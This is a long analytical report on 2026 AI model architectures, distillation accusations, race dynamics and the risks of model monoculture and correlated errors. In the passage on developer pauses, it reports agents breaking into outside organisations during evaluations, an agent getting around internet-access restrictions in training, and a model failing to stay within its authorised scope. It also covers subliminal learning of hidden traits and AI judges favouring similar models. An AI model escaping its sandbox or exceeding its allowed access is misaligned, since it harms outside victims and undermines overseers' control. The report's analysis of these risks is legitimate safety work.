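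Researchers have searched for architectures automatically for years, with useful but limited results. In *Primer* (2021), David So and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary search to modify the transformer. They reported that a 1.9-billion-parameter model needed about a third of the usual training computation, and they credited most of the gain to two simple changes. One was a short convolution after the queries, keys and values. Moonshot's linear layers now include short convolutions too. Automatic search can therefore find useful components, but this one improved the transformer rather than replacing it.

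Published gains often don't carry over to other settings. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues, also at Google, tested many proposed changes to the transformer under the same conditions. Most of the changes gave no meaningful improvement, whether or not a search had produced them.

A more recent system did much more of the research itself. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that proposed, programmed and tested new forms of linear attention. They ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 hours of processor time and reported 106 designs that set a new state of the art among linear-attention models. Each experiment averaged about 11 hours, so the models were small. Choosing the best results from so many tests also favors designs that scored well by luck. If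 all 1,773 designs had been equally good and their scores varied only by chance, about 40 would still have scored more than two standard deviations above the average.

Testing a candidate design takes more compute than proposing one. MiniMax needed two large training runs to test one kind of sparse attention, and an AI system that proposes a thousand candidates doesn't reduce the compute each test needs. Dubach cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that computing attention must take quadratic time in the length of the input unless a major conjecture in complexity theory is false. A fast way to compute attention exactly probably doesn't exist, so a search would have to find a good enough substitute.

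Automated search seems most likely to speed up the move to hybrids. FlashMorph2 already automates part of that move, and developers can check each hybrid against the original model. Searching for a system that keeps learning for months is much harder to automate, because each candidate might take months to test.

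## How competition among open, Chinese and Western developers affects innovation and stability

Testing a new component at scale takes an expensive training run, so a developer that publishes its designs saves its competitors much of the expense of finding good ones. Chinese developers and NVIDIA publish a great deal, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the designs of their best models mostly secret.

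### Where four components went

DeepSeek published latent attention in 2024 and sparse attention in September 2025. Moonshot published Kimi Delta Attention a month later. In December 2025, NVIDIA described LatentMoE, a form of mixture of experts, in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). All four techniques appear in three models that Chinese developers released between July and October 2026, including GLM-5.3-Flash from the Beijing developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

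| Component | Kimi K3 (July) | GLM-5.3-Flash (August) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent attention (DeepSeek) | 24 layers | 11 layers, made sparse | Replaced by sparse attention |
| Sparse attention (DeepSeek) | None | The same 11 layers | 24 layers |
| Delta attention (Moonshot) | 69 layers | 34 layers | 69 layers |
| LatentMoE (NVIDIA) | Yes | No | Yes |

The layer counts for Z.ai's model come from Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. Raschka also found a fifth borrowed part, a DeepSeek method for carrying information between layers.

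Delta attention has the longest history. The research firm SemiAnalysis (2026) traces it back through Gated DeltaNet and DeltaNet to plain linear attention. Songlin Yang at MIT and two NVIDIA researchers developed Gated DeltaNet, and Moonshot refined its gates. Z.ai then combined Moonshot's layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention. In its documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, Z.ai calls the result the first open-source frontier model to mix sparse and linear attention. Two months later, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro with the same combination. Moonshot may have followed Z.ai, or it may have had the idea independently, since both components had been public for about a year.

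American and Chinese developers also borrowed from each other in the case of LatentMoE. In *LatentMoE*, Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested NVIDIA's idea on small models that used the architecture and training settings of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For larger models, they used DeepSeek's method of spreading work evenly among experts. Moonshot then adopted NVIDIA's design for K3, about seven months after NVIDIA first described it.

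Developers modified the designs they borrowed. LatentMoE shrinks each token's vector before sending it to the experts. NVIDIA's example shrinks the vector to a quarter of its size, while Moonshot shrinks it to half. Z.ai merges every four of the indexer's keys into one, which reduces the largest remaining use of memory in designs like K3.1 Pro.

### Shared parts in new combinations

Because developers publish their work, these models have become less like the standard transformer and more like each other. A developer in 2024 who wanted a kind of attention that needed less computation had few options tested at large scale. By late 2026 there were several, and Z.ai could assemble a new combination without inventing the main parts. But the combinations are similar. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which includes a census of model designs, finds that the most common share of layers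 able to search the whole text in 2026 is about one in four. The share is 26% in K3 and 24% in Z.ai's model.

It's hard to know what would have happened without publication, but more likely than not, most companies would have stayed with ordinary attention, because few can afford to test many alternatives. Each might instead have invented something different, which would have meant more variety. NVIDIA tested LatentMoE with up to 95 billion parameters and more than a trillion training tokens, and Moonshot didn't have to repeat those experiments from the beginning.

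Companies share software too. Moonshot released its fast attention code and a library for moving data between a model's experts, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure after shaking up* (2026). Delta attention didn't work with the usual method of reusing computation for a shared prompt, so Moonshot wrote a new method and gave it to the vLLM project, according to LeMagIT's *Kimi K3* (2026). This removes one of the obstacles Sun listed when MiniMax abandoned linear attention.

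The trained models come with more conditions than the ideas behind them. A company that sells access to K3.1 Pro and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Very popular products must also display the model's name. Anyone can still read how the layers work and build their own, including closed developers, who share much less in return.

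Competition within China seems to matter as much as competition with America. Before Moonshot announced K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026, the largest Chinese models had 1.6 trillion, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. Three days after the announcement, Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion, and MiniMax was already working on one with 2.7 trillion.

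### Do chip restrictions produce efficient designs?

The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China. Many people claim these limits force Chinese developers to invent designs that need less computation.

K3 fits the claim fairly well. Tencent Technology (2026), in a Chinese explainer of *Kimi K3*, points out that the model is both deeper than its predecessor K2 and able to read much longer texts, so using latent attention in all 93 layers would have taken far too much computation. Moonshot also wanted each token to go to 16 experts instead of 8. That would have doubled the data sent between chips, but halving the vectors cancelled the increase exactly:

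- K2 sent 8 × 7,168 = 57,344 numbers per token in each expert layer.
- K3 sends 16 × 3,584 = 57,344.

Moonshot hasn't disclosed which chips it trained on or how many. The explainer's guess is that Moonshot had thousands of chips comparable to NVIDIA's Hopper generation but no large installations of the newer GB200 systems. The notes to Moonshot's benchmark results in *Kimi K3* mention tests on H20s, a weaker chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market.

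Z.ai's evidence is more direct. For a week before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash, it offered the model anonymously and ran all the traffic on Chinese chips. It says those chips are limited mainly by how much memory they have and how fast they can read from it. Its engineers tripled the speed of their first version by storing numbers with fewer bits, dividing layers among chips and rewriting the software. Z.ai says the cost per token is now comparable to that of mainstream NVIDIA chips, though no outsider has confirmed this.

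Better chips don't remove the incentive to design efficient models. NVIDIA is the best example, because it makes the chips that others can't get and still designed LatentMoE to reduce memory traffic. Elango and colleagues calculated that an expert on a GB200 has to process about 1,400 tokens at once before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Services that need quick answers usually supply only a few hundred, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory. In high-volume use, the bottleneck is communication between chips, which took about nine times as long as the experts' calculations in their example.

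Moonshot also used its efficiency savings to build a bigger model rather than a cheaper one. It recommends running K3 on at least 64 chips, which have about 9 terabytes of memory in total if they are H200s, the chips Moonshot itself uses. In July, Artificial Analysis put K3's average cost at $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Restrictions probably influence which efficiency improvements Chinese engineers work on first, especially when they run models on domestic chips. But restrictions don't explain efficient architectures in general very well, since a company with plenty of chips developed the same kind of design. A proper test would compare Chinese models with closed American ones, but the American developers don't publish the details of their models.

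### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company can distil its own large model into a smaller one, and Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, says Anthropic does this. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

Anthropic made its first accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make K3 (The Insider, *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов, через которые китайская Moonshot AI тайно использовала*). Researchers replied that nobody had produced evidence of this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s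 Kimi K3*).

In September, Anthropic published much more detail, saying Moonshot had secretly passed its customers' questions to Claude and returned the answers as if they came from Kimi. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that nearly 300,000 requests went through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The total from May to July was more than 23 million exchanges, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Xiaomi of rerouting users, and Z.ai and SenseTime of similar extraction. Moonshot declined to comment.

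OpenAI followed with its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, saying it had disrupted a campaign by more than 15,000 users to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It linked a core group of those users to Moonshot. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) places the accusation in the context of rising tension between Washington and Beijing. The Information later reported, citing anonymous sources, that K3.1 Pro and a DeepSeek model relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities Through Distillation* notes that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to support this. Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation.

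China's Ministry of Commerce calls the American charges groundless. It argues that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, so calling it an attack is a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary, but that doesn't resolve the charge about fake accounts, or the privacy problem if Kimi users' questions went to another company without their knowledge.

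Anthropic has stronger evidence for some parts of its accusation than for others. It can see the requests on its own servers, but it has to infer who controlled the accounts. It can't see Moonshot's training data, so its claim that the answers were used to train Kimi is also an inference. That claim is unproven but plausible, because there are few other good reasons to collect millions of reasoning transcripts.

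The dates also limit how much K3 could have gained from Fable 5. Anthropic published Fable 5's documentation only on 9 June, and Moonshot released K3 in mid-July. Pre-training a model of K3's size takes months, so Fable 5's answers could hardly have affected more than the last stages of training. Moonshot had more time to use them for K3.1 Pro.

The amount of text is small by pre-training standards. If an average exchange had 2,000 tokens, 23 million exchanges would make 46 billion tokens, about 0.15% of the 30 trillion that Z.ai used to pre-train GLM-5.3-Flash. (Moonshot hasn't published a figure for K3.) But 46 billion tokens would be a lot for later training, because a model can learn much from relatively few examples of good reasoning.

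Distillation can't explain K3's architecture, though, because Claude's answers don't reveal how many layers Claude has or what kind of attention it uses. The design of K3's layers came from published research, even if K3 later learned some of its behaviour from Claude. So two developers' models can have different architectures and still have learned some of the same habits from one American model.

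Closed developers can make copying harder. Anthropic says its new safeguards cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99%. The Information's sources say the Chinese companies then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were weaker. If so, one company's defences mostly shift the copying to a competitor.

### How close the competitors are

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models overall by about four months in 2026. This lag is the time since a leading model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. It depends on which tests go into the score, so a single figure can hide large differences between skills.

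On general tests, the gap between open and closed models looks small. In July, K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, within three points of the leaders and 13 above its predecessor, K2.6. Artificial Analysis then changed the index, which lowered K3's score to 44, so the July figures aren't directly comparable with later ones. In October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the newer version. KV.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists only three models above it: Claude Opus 5.5 with 58, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 56 each. The gap between open-weight and closed models fell from 12 points to 3.

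K3.1 Pro therefore scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on this index seven weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. One index isn't enough to show that K3.1 Pro is the better model, but the result fits a lag of months better than a lag of years.

K3's history is a reason not to read too much into such scores. K3 nearly matched GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 13%, while Astra, a newer model, scored 58.2%. K3.1 Pro then reached 65.7%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the gains to much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Such a jump in three months suggests that K3's parity in July depended partly on the tests being of a familiar kind, and that a company with enough computation can close a particular gap quickly.

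The gap was wider in computer security. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills alone. The Decoder reports that K3 was far behind the frontier in the institute's test of these skills, and was also weak in mathematics. The Decoder suggests that both weaknesses could be a sign of distillation, since a copied model may do well only where it has many examples to copy. They could equally have arisen because the developer focused mainly on programming and office work.

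*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated multi-step attack, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model.

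The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Ordinary customers don't get that version, so the comparison is a better measure of the developers' technical lead than of what an attacker could use.

Even this lead may have shrunk since. On Moonshot's internal test of recently discovered software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the problems and the open-weight K3.1 Pro solved 81%, even though Moonshot had removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still worse at cybersecurity than the best closed models.

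### A model of an unsafe race

Close competition may also tempt developers to take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

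A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader then chooses

s = Δ / e

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Any more caution would let the second team win by taking fewer precautions, and make it worthwhile to do so.

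To see why, suppose capability is measured in months and full precautions take a team 12 months. The leader is 4 months ahead and enmity is 0.8. Under the formula, the leader can spend 4/0.8 = 5 months on precautions, so s is 5/12, or 0.42. The second team could win only by spending less than 1 month, for a payoff of at most 1/12, or 0.083. Losing gives it 0.2 × 0.42, also 0.083, so it gains nothing by rushing. If the leader spent 6 months instead, the second team would rush, because it could win by spending just under 2 months, for a payoff of about 0.17, compared with 0.10 for losing.

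With a lead of 4 months the chance of disaster is still 58%. With a lead of 2 months it is 79%.

More teams make a small lead more likely. If capabilities fall at random within a range of 12 months, the average lead is 12/(n + 1) months. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. In that case every team chooses the same level of safety, which with these numbers is 1/(ne). Averaged over many races, the chance of disaster is:

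| Teams | Average lead | Everyone's capability known | Nobody's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 59% | 38% |
| 3 | 3 months | 69% | 58% |
| 5 | 2 months | 79% | 75% |

The percentages depend on invented inputs and don't estimate any real risk. The direction of the effects matters more. Adding teams raises the danger in both columns. Letting teams know each other's capabilities also raises it, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues.

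An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and enmity (e) is very low. With e at 0.1, adding a third team slightly lowers the chance of disaster, from 39% to 37.5%. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, and a more capable team can be more cautious without losing its lead.

If the model is even roughly right, published components have a drawback as well as a benefit, because they help weaker developers catch up and so shrink Δ. Defences against distillation would have the opposite effect by protecting the leader's margin, but the accusations and threats around them probably increase enmity between American and Chinese developers.

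The model assumes a single prize that ends the race. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues replaced its single choice with repeated choices between safe, slow work and fast, unsafe work. An unsafe team risks a setback that wipes out its gains. If supremacy is only a few steps away, unsafe teams tend to win, leaving society worse off. If it takes many steps, unsafe teams are more likely to suffer a setback along the way, and caution can be the better strategy. Han and colleagues even find that in some long races, teams take fewer risks than would be best for society. Regulation that helps in one kind of race can therefore do harm in another.

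Competition between AI developers so far looks more like the long race. Several companies have held the lead, none has kept it, and each expects to release another model within months. But some believe that AI systems will soon speed up their own development, so they may act as if the short race has already begun.

### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's policy moved in the direction the first model predicts. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to s = Δ/e, since caution depends on the size of the lead. With rivals two or three points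 behind on a general index, Anthropic might seldom have a significant lead.

The change is defensible, because if one careful company stops and the others don't, the least careful company may take the lead. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them stops. Some executives now favour slowing down together for this reason.

Later in the year, two leading developers paused some of their work anyway. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning of its newest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during evaluations. On 31 August, the company wrote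 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access on the 20th and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. Press Trust of India described the incident in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, and the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

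These cases are good evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, in which close competitors never slow down by choice. OpenAI gave up a planned release of its flagship model while Anthropic, Meta and Google were all launching new models. This is the most impressive case, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had the model. The training pauses came after real incidents, some with outside victims.

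Such pauses are weaker evidence that developers value safety above winning. An agent that attacks other companies exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so pausing can be the profitable choice. This fits Han and colleagues' model, in which unsafe teams suffer setbacks themselves. The profit motive is less reassuring for dangers that would stay hidden until after a release or fall mainly on other people.

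The first pauses were also short. Two weeks is about an eighth of Epoch's four-month lag, and OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after it restarted the large training run. Anthropic paused some of its own training at about the same time, so each company lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone. Outsiders know most of this only from the companies' statements and can't check how much work stopped.

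Nobody can observe how the same companies would have behaved without rivals. They might have paused for longer, or they might have noticed fewer problems, since competitors and outside investigators also expose companies' failures. It is also unclear how far the longer pause set OpenAI back. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro overtook Astra on the Artificial Analysis index less than a month after OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, but it might have done so anyway. OpenAI continued to compete and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by December.

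## The case that a variety of models is safer

Competition may make developers less careful, but it also produces different models, which some researchers consider a safety benefit. They often compare AI to farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field holds the same strain of wheat. Similarly, if every company and government office relied on one AI model, which researchers call a monoculture, one fault could affect all of them at once. With several different models, a fault in one affects only that model's users, and the other models may catch its errors.

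Using several models limits how far a fault spreads but makes it more likely that at least one model is faulty. Suppose, for illustration, that each model has a 5% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. If everyone uses the same model, there is a 5% chance that everyone is affected. If users divide equally among five models whose faults are independent, the chance that everyone is affected falls to about one in three million, but the chance that at least one model is faulty rises to 23%. The average share of users affected is 5% either way. Variety therefore replaces a rare, total failure with more frequent partial ones. This is safer if society can recover from partial failures, but more dangerous if a single faulty model could do irreparable harm.

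### What a second model is worth

The value of using one model to check another depends on how often they fail together. If the first model fails on a share p of cases, and the second fails on a share c of those same cases, then

P(both fail) = p × c

Suppose a second model checks the first, and each fails on 1% of cases. In a million cases, the first model would fail 10,000 times. If the two models' failures are independent, the second would also fail on 1% of those cases, leaving 100 failures uncaught. If their failures are correlated, so that the second fails on 60% of those cases, 6,000 would go uncaught.

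Testing the models one at a time can't reveal this difference, because each fails on 1% of cases either way. To learn how much protection a second model adds, a company has to test both on the same cases and count the shared failures.

### Why everyone may choose the same model

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a monoculture can do harm even without a sudden fault. They consider firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own assessors or with a shared algorithm that is slightly more accurate. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

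Take two firms and three candidates, one excellent and two poor, with one of the poor candidates slightly worse than the other. Rankings with more pairs of candidates in the wrong order are less likely. Each wrong pair multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.45 for the algorithm and by 0.5 for a firm's own assessors, so the algorithm makes fewer mistakes. A firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate is then:

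| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 43.9% | 46.5% |
| Firm uses its own assessors | 43.0% | 44.2% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each has a 43.9% chance of hiring the excellent candidate, compared with 44.2% if both use their less accurate assessors. If the algorithm ranks her last, both firms miss her, whereas with separate assessors, one firm may still hire her when the other's assessor ranks her last.

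So buyers who each pick the best available model may not end up with the variety that would serve them best as a group. The loss may be small, though. It is less than half a percentage point per firm in this example. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves the question open for other markets, including Kleinberg and Raghavan's.

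### The same person rejected everywhere

An average also doesn't show who bears the errors. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied "outcome homogenisation", in which the same people get bad results from every decision-maker. They proposed that this is more common when decision-makers share components, such as training data or an underlying model. Their experiments supported this for shared training data, but gave mixed results for shared underlying models.

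Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated hiring with 20 language models and 60 real résumés. Every firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would get no interview. If all 20 used one model, 75% would get none. When the firms used different models, around 20% still got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of these rejections were unfair.

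Some results in the same study count against variety. When Kim and colleagues gave each firm one job to fill, a shared model left applicants who got offers better off, because they had more firms to choose from. The firms hired the best candidates when they used the latest models, which were more accurate individually but also more alike than a random selection. Choosing a worse model for the sake of variety can therefore do more harm than good.

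### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim and colleagues also compared models on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company has announced any connection between them.

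When two models both get a question wrong, it is worse if they give the same wrong answer. If their answers differ, a user knows that at least one is wrong, but when they agree, the second answer seems to confirm the first.

This 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the c in the formula above. The study's averages for Helm imply that a typical model got about 29% of the questions wrong and that a typical model from another company failed on about 57% of those, which is a rough value for c. Both models therefore failed on about 16% of all questions, compared with about 8% if their failures had been independent, partly because some questions are hard for every model. A second model is no more useful as a check when failures overlap for this reason, but c could be quite different for rare, dangerous failures as a result.

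Studies from 2026 mostly agree that errors overlap, including on tasks other than general knowledge:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, whereas those between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.
- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. Their errors had correlations of about 0.65 after adjustments for extreme questions. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this.
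- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%.

In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. The models did differ, but the majority often outvoted the one that was right. Variety helps only if users can tell which model to trust, for example by running a program to see whether it works.

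Comparing models in pairs can also miss part of the danger. Suppose models A, B and C answer two sets of four questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set: who fails | Nobody | A and B | A and C | B and C |
| Second set: who fails | A, B and C | A | B | C |

In both sets, each model fails on two questions and each pair fails together on one, exactly as independence would predict. But all three fail together on none of the questions in the first set and on a quarter of those in the second.

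*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar result in a test of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A calculation that accounted for the correlation between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the exact size of the excess is uncertain. But no vote among the models could have scored above 94.8% on this test, because every answer to those 17 problems was wrong.

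### One model as another's judge

Shared errors matter most where people use AI systems to supervise other AI systems. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models, in simplified form, as

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. Two models that are each right on 90% of ten-option questions would agree on about 81% by chance. If they agree on 87%, their similarity is about 0.31. Without this adjustment, any two accurate models would look similar because they are usually both right.

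Nine models then judged other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. All nine tended to give higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after an adjustment for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, against 51% for the Llama model). So using a different model as the judge doesn't remove the bias if that model tends to make the same mistakes.

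Goel and colleagues also found that when a stronger model was trained on a weaker model's answers, it improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. This is some of the better evidence for variety, because the weaker model contributed knowledge that the stronger one lacked.

### Architecture, developer, data and accuracy

Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effects of developer, architecture and accuracy statistically. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong:

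| Factor | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | Not tested |
| Both models well above average in accuracy | +5.0 | +13.6 |

"Well above average" means one standard deviation above the mean. On Helm, which includes many of the leading closed models of its time, accuracy mattered about six times as much as a shared developer. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. This weakens the argument, because people will want to give the most important work to the most accurate models.

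The architecture figure is harder to interpret because the Hugging Face list includes many models that users made by further training someone else's model. These models share the original's architecture and most of what it learned, so the 7.6 points probably include effects of shared parameters and data.

A more direct test comes from the Falcon models of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Goel and colleagues compared a Falcon model built on Mamba, a Falcon transformer, and transformers of about the same size from the Llama and Mistral families. Each cell with two numbers gives the similarity to Llama first and to Mistral second:

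| Pair | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and other developers' transformers | 0.017 and 0.011 | 0.067 and 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and other developers' transformers | 0.042 and 0.024 | 0.173 and 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Similarity rose after instruction tuning in every row of the table, perhaps because developers use similar examples. But the table is also consistent with architecture having a considerable effect. Falcon's Mamba model was 55 to 63% less similar to Llama and Mistral than Falcon's transformer was. After instruction tuning, Falcon's transformer was more similar to other developers' transformers than to Falcon's Mamba model.

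The test used only one Mamba model and one Falcon transformer at each stage. The two may have had different training data, and the researchers matched the accuracy of Llama and Mistral to the Mamba model but not to the Falcon transformer. The test also didn't cover hybrids, which might fall anywhere in between.

The evidence on model families is weaker still. On a mixture of tests, Chen found that errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. The study of small models' numerical estimates found no clear difference between the two. Changing supplier seems to help only a little. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of AI to write and test software, attributes this to different suppliers training on overlapping public text, sometimes starting from the same base model, and testing their models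 on the same benchmarks. It cites a test in which combining models made shared failures less common, but reliability improved by less than half as much as it would have if the models' failures were independent.

### Similar ideas and similar errors

Models can also give similar responses to questions with no correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. They turned the responses into vectors and measured similarity by how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. For pairs of different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

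Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the comparison needs a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated requests, which naturally have very little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that their typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72. So the lower end of Jiang's range may reflect little more than a shared topic and style.

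Some of the effect remained. Pairs in the original study had a similarity above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In a new test with 15 recent models, 80.5% of metaphors about time still included a river. Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied responses just by changing the prompt. Neither study included human responses for comparison, so they don't show whether people would have been much more original.

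Similarity of ideas is a poor guide to whether models share failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. After a correction for chance, pairs whose open-ended answers differed most in meaning shared wrong answers about as often as pairs whose answers differed least. The researchers also measured how much space they saved by compressing two models' answers together, as in a zip file. A larger saving means that the texts have more patterns in common. By this measure, after adjusting for character frequency, the correlated-failure score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different.

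That is the best evidence here that choosing the right mix of models can reduce shared failures. But even the most different pairs shared more failures than expected by chance, and the study doesn't show that making a model's writing less similar to other models' writing would make its errors more independent.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Shared starting parameters may carry a less visible risk. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning". They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a strong preference for cats, and had it produce unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers sometimes developed the same preference, though the data never mentioned cats. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model.

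A simplified version of the mathematics helps to explain this condition. Let the student have the base model's parameters, and let the teacher's differ from them by a small change Δ, which produces the trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each parameter. One step of training the student to copy the teacher changes its parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive step size. The overlap between this change and Δ is

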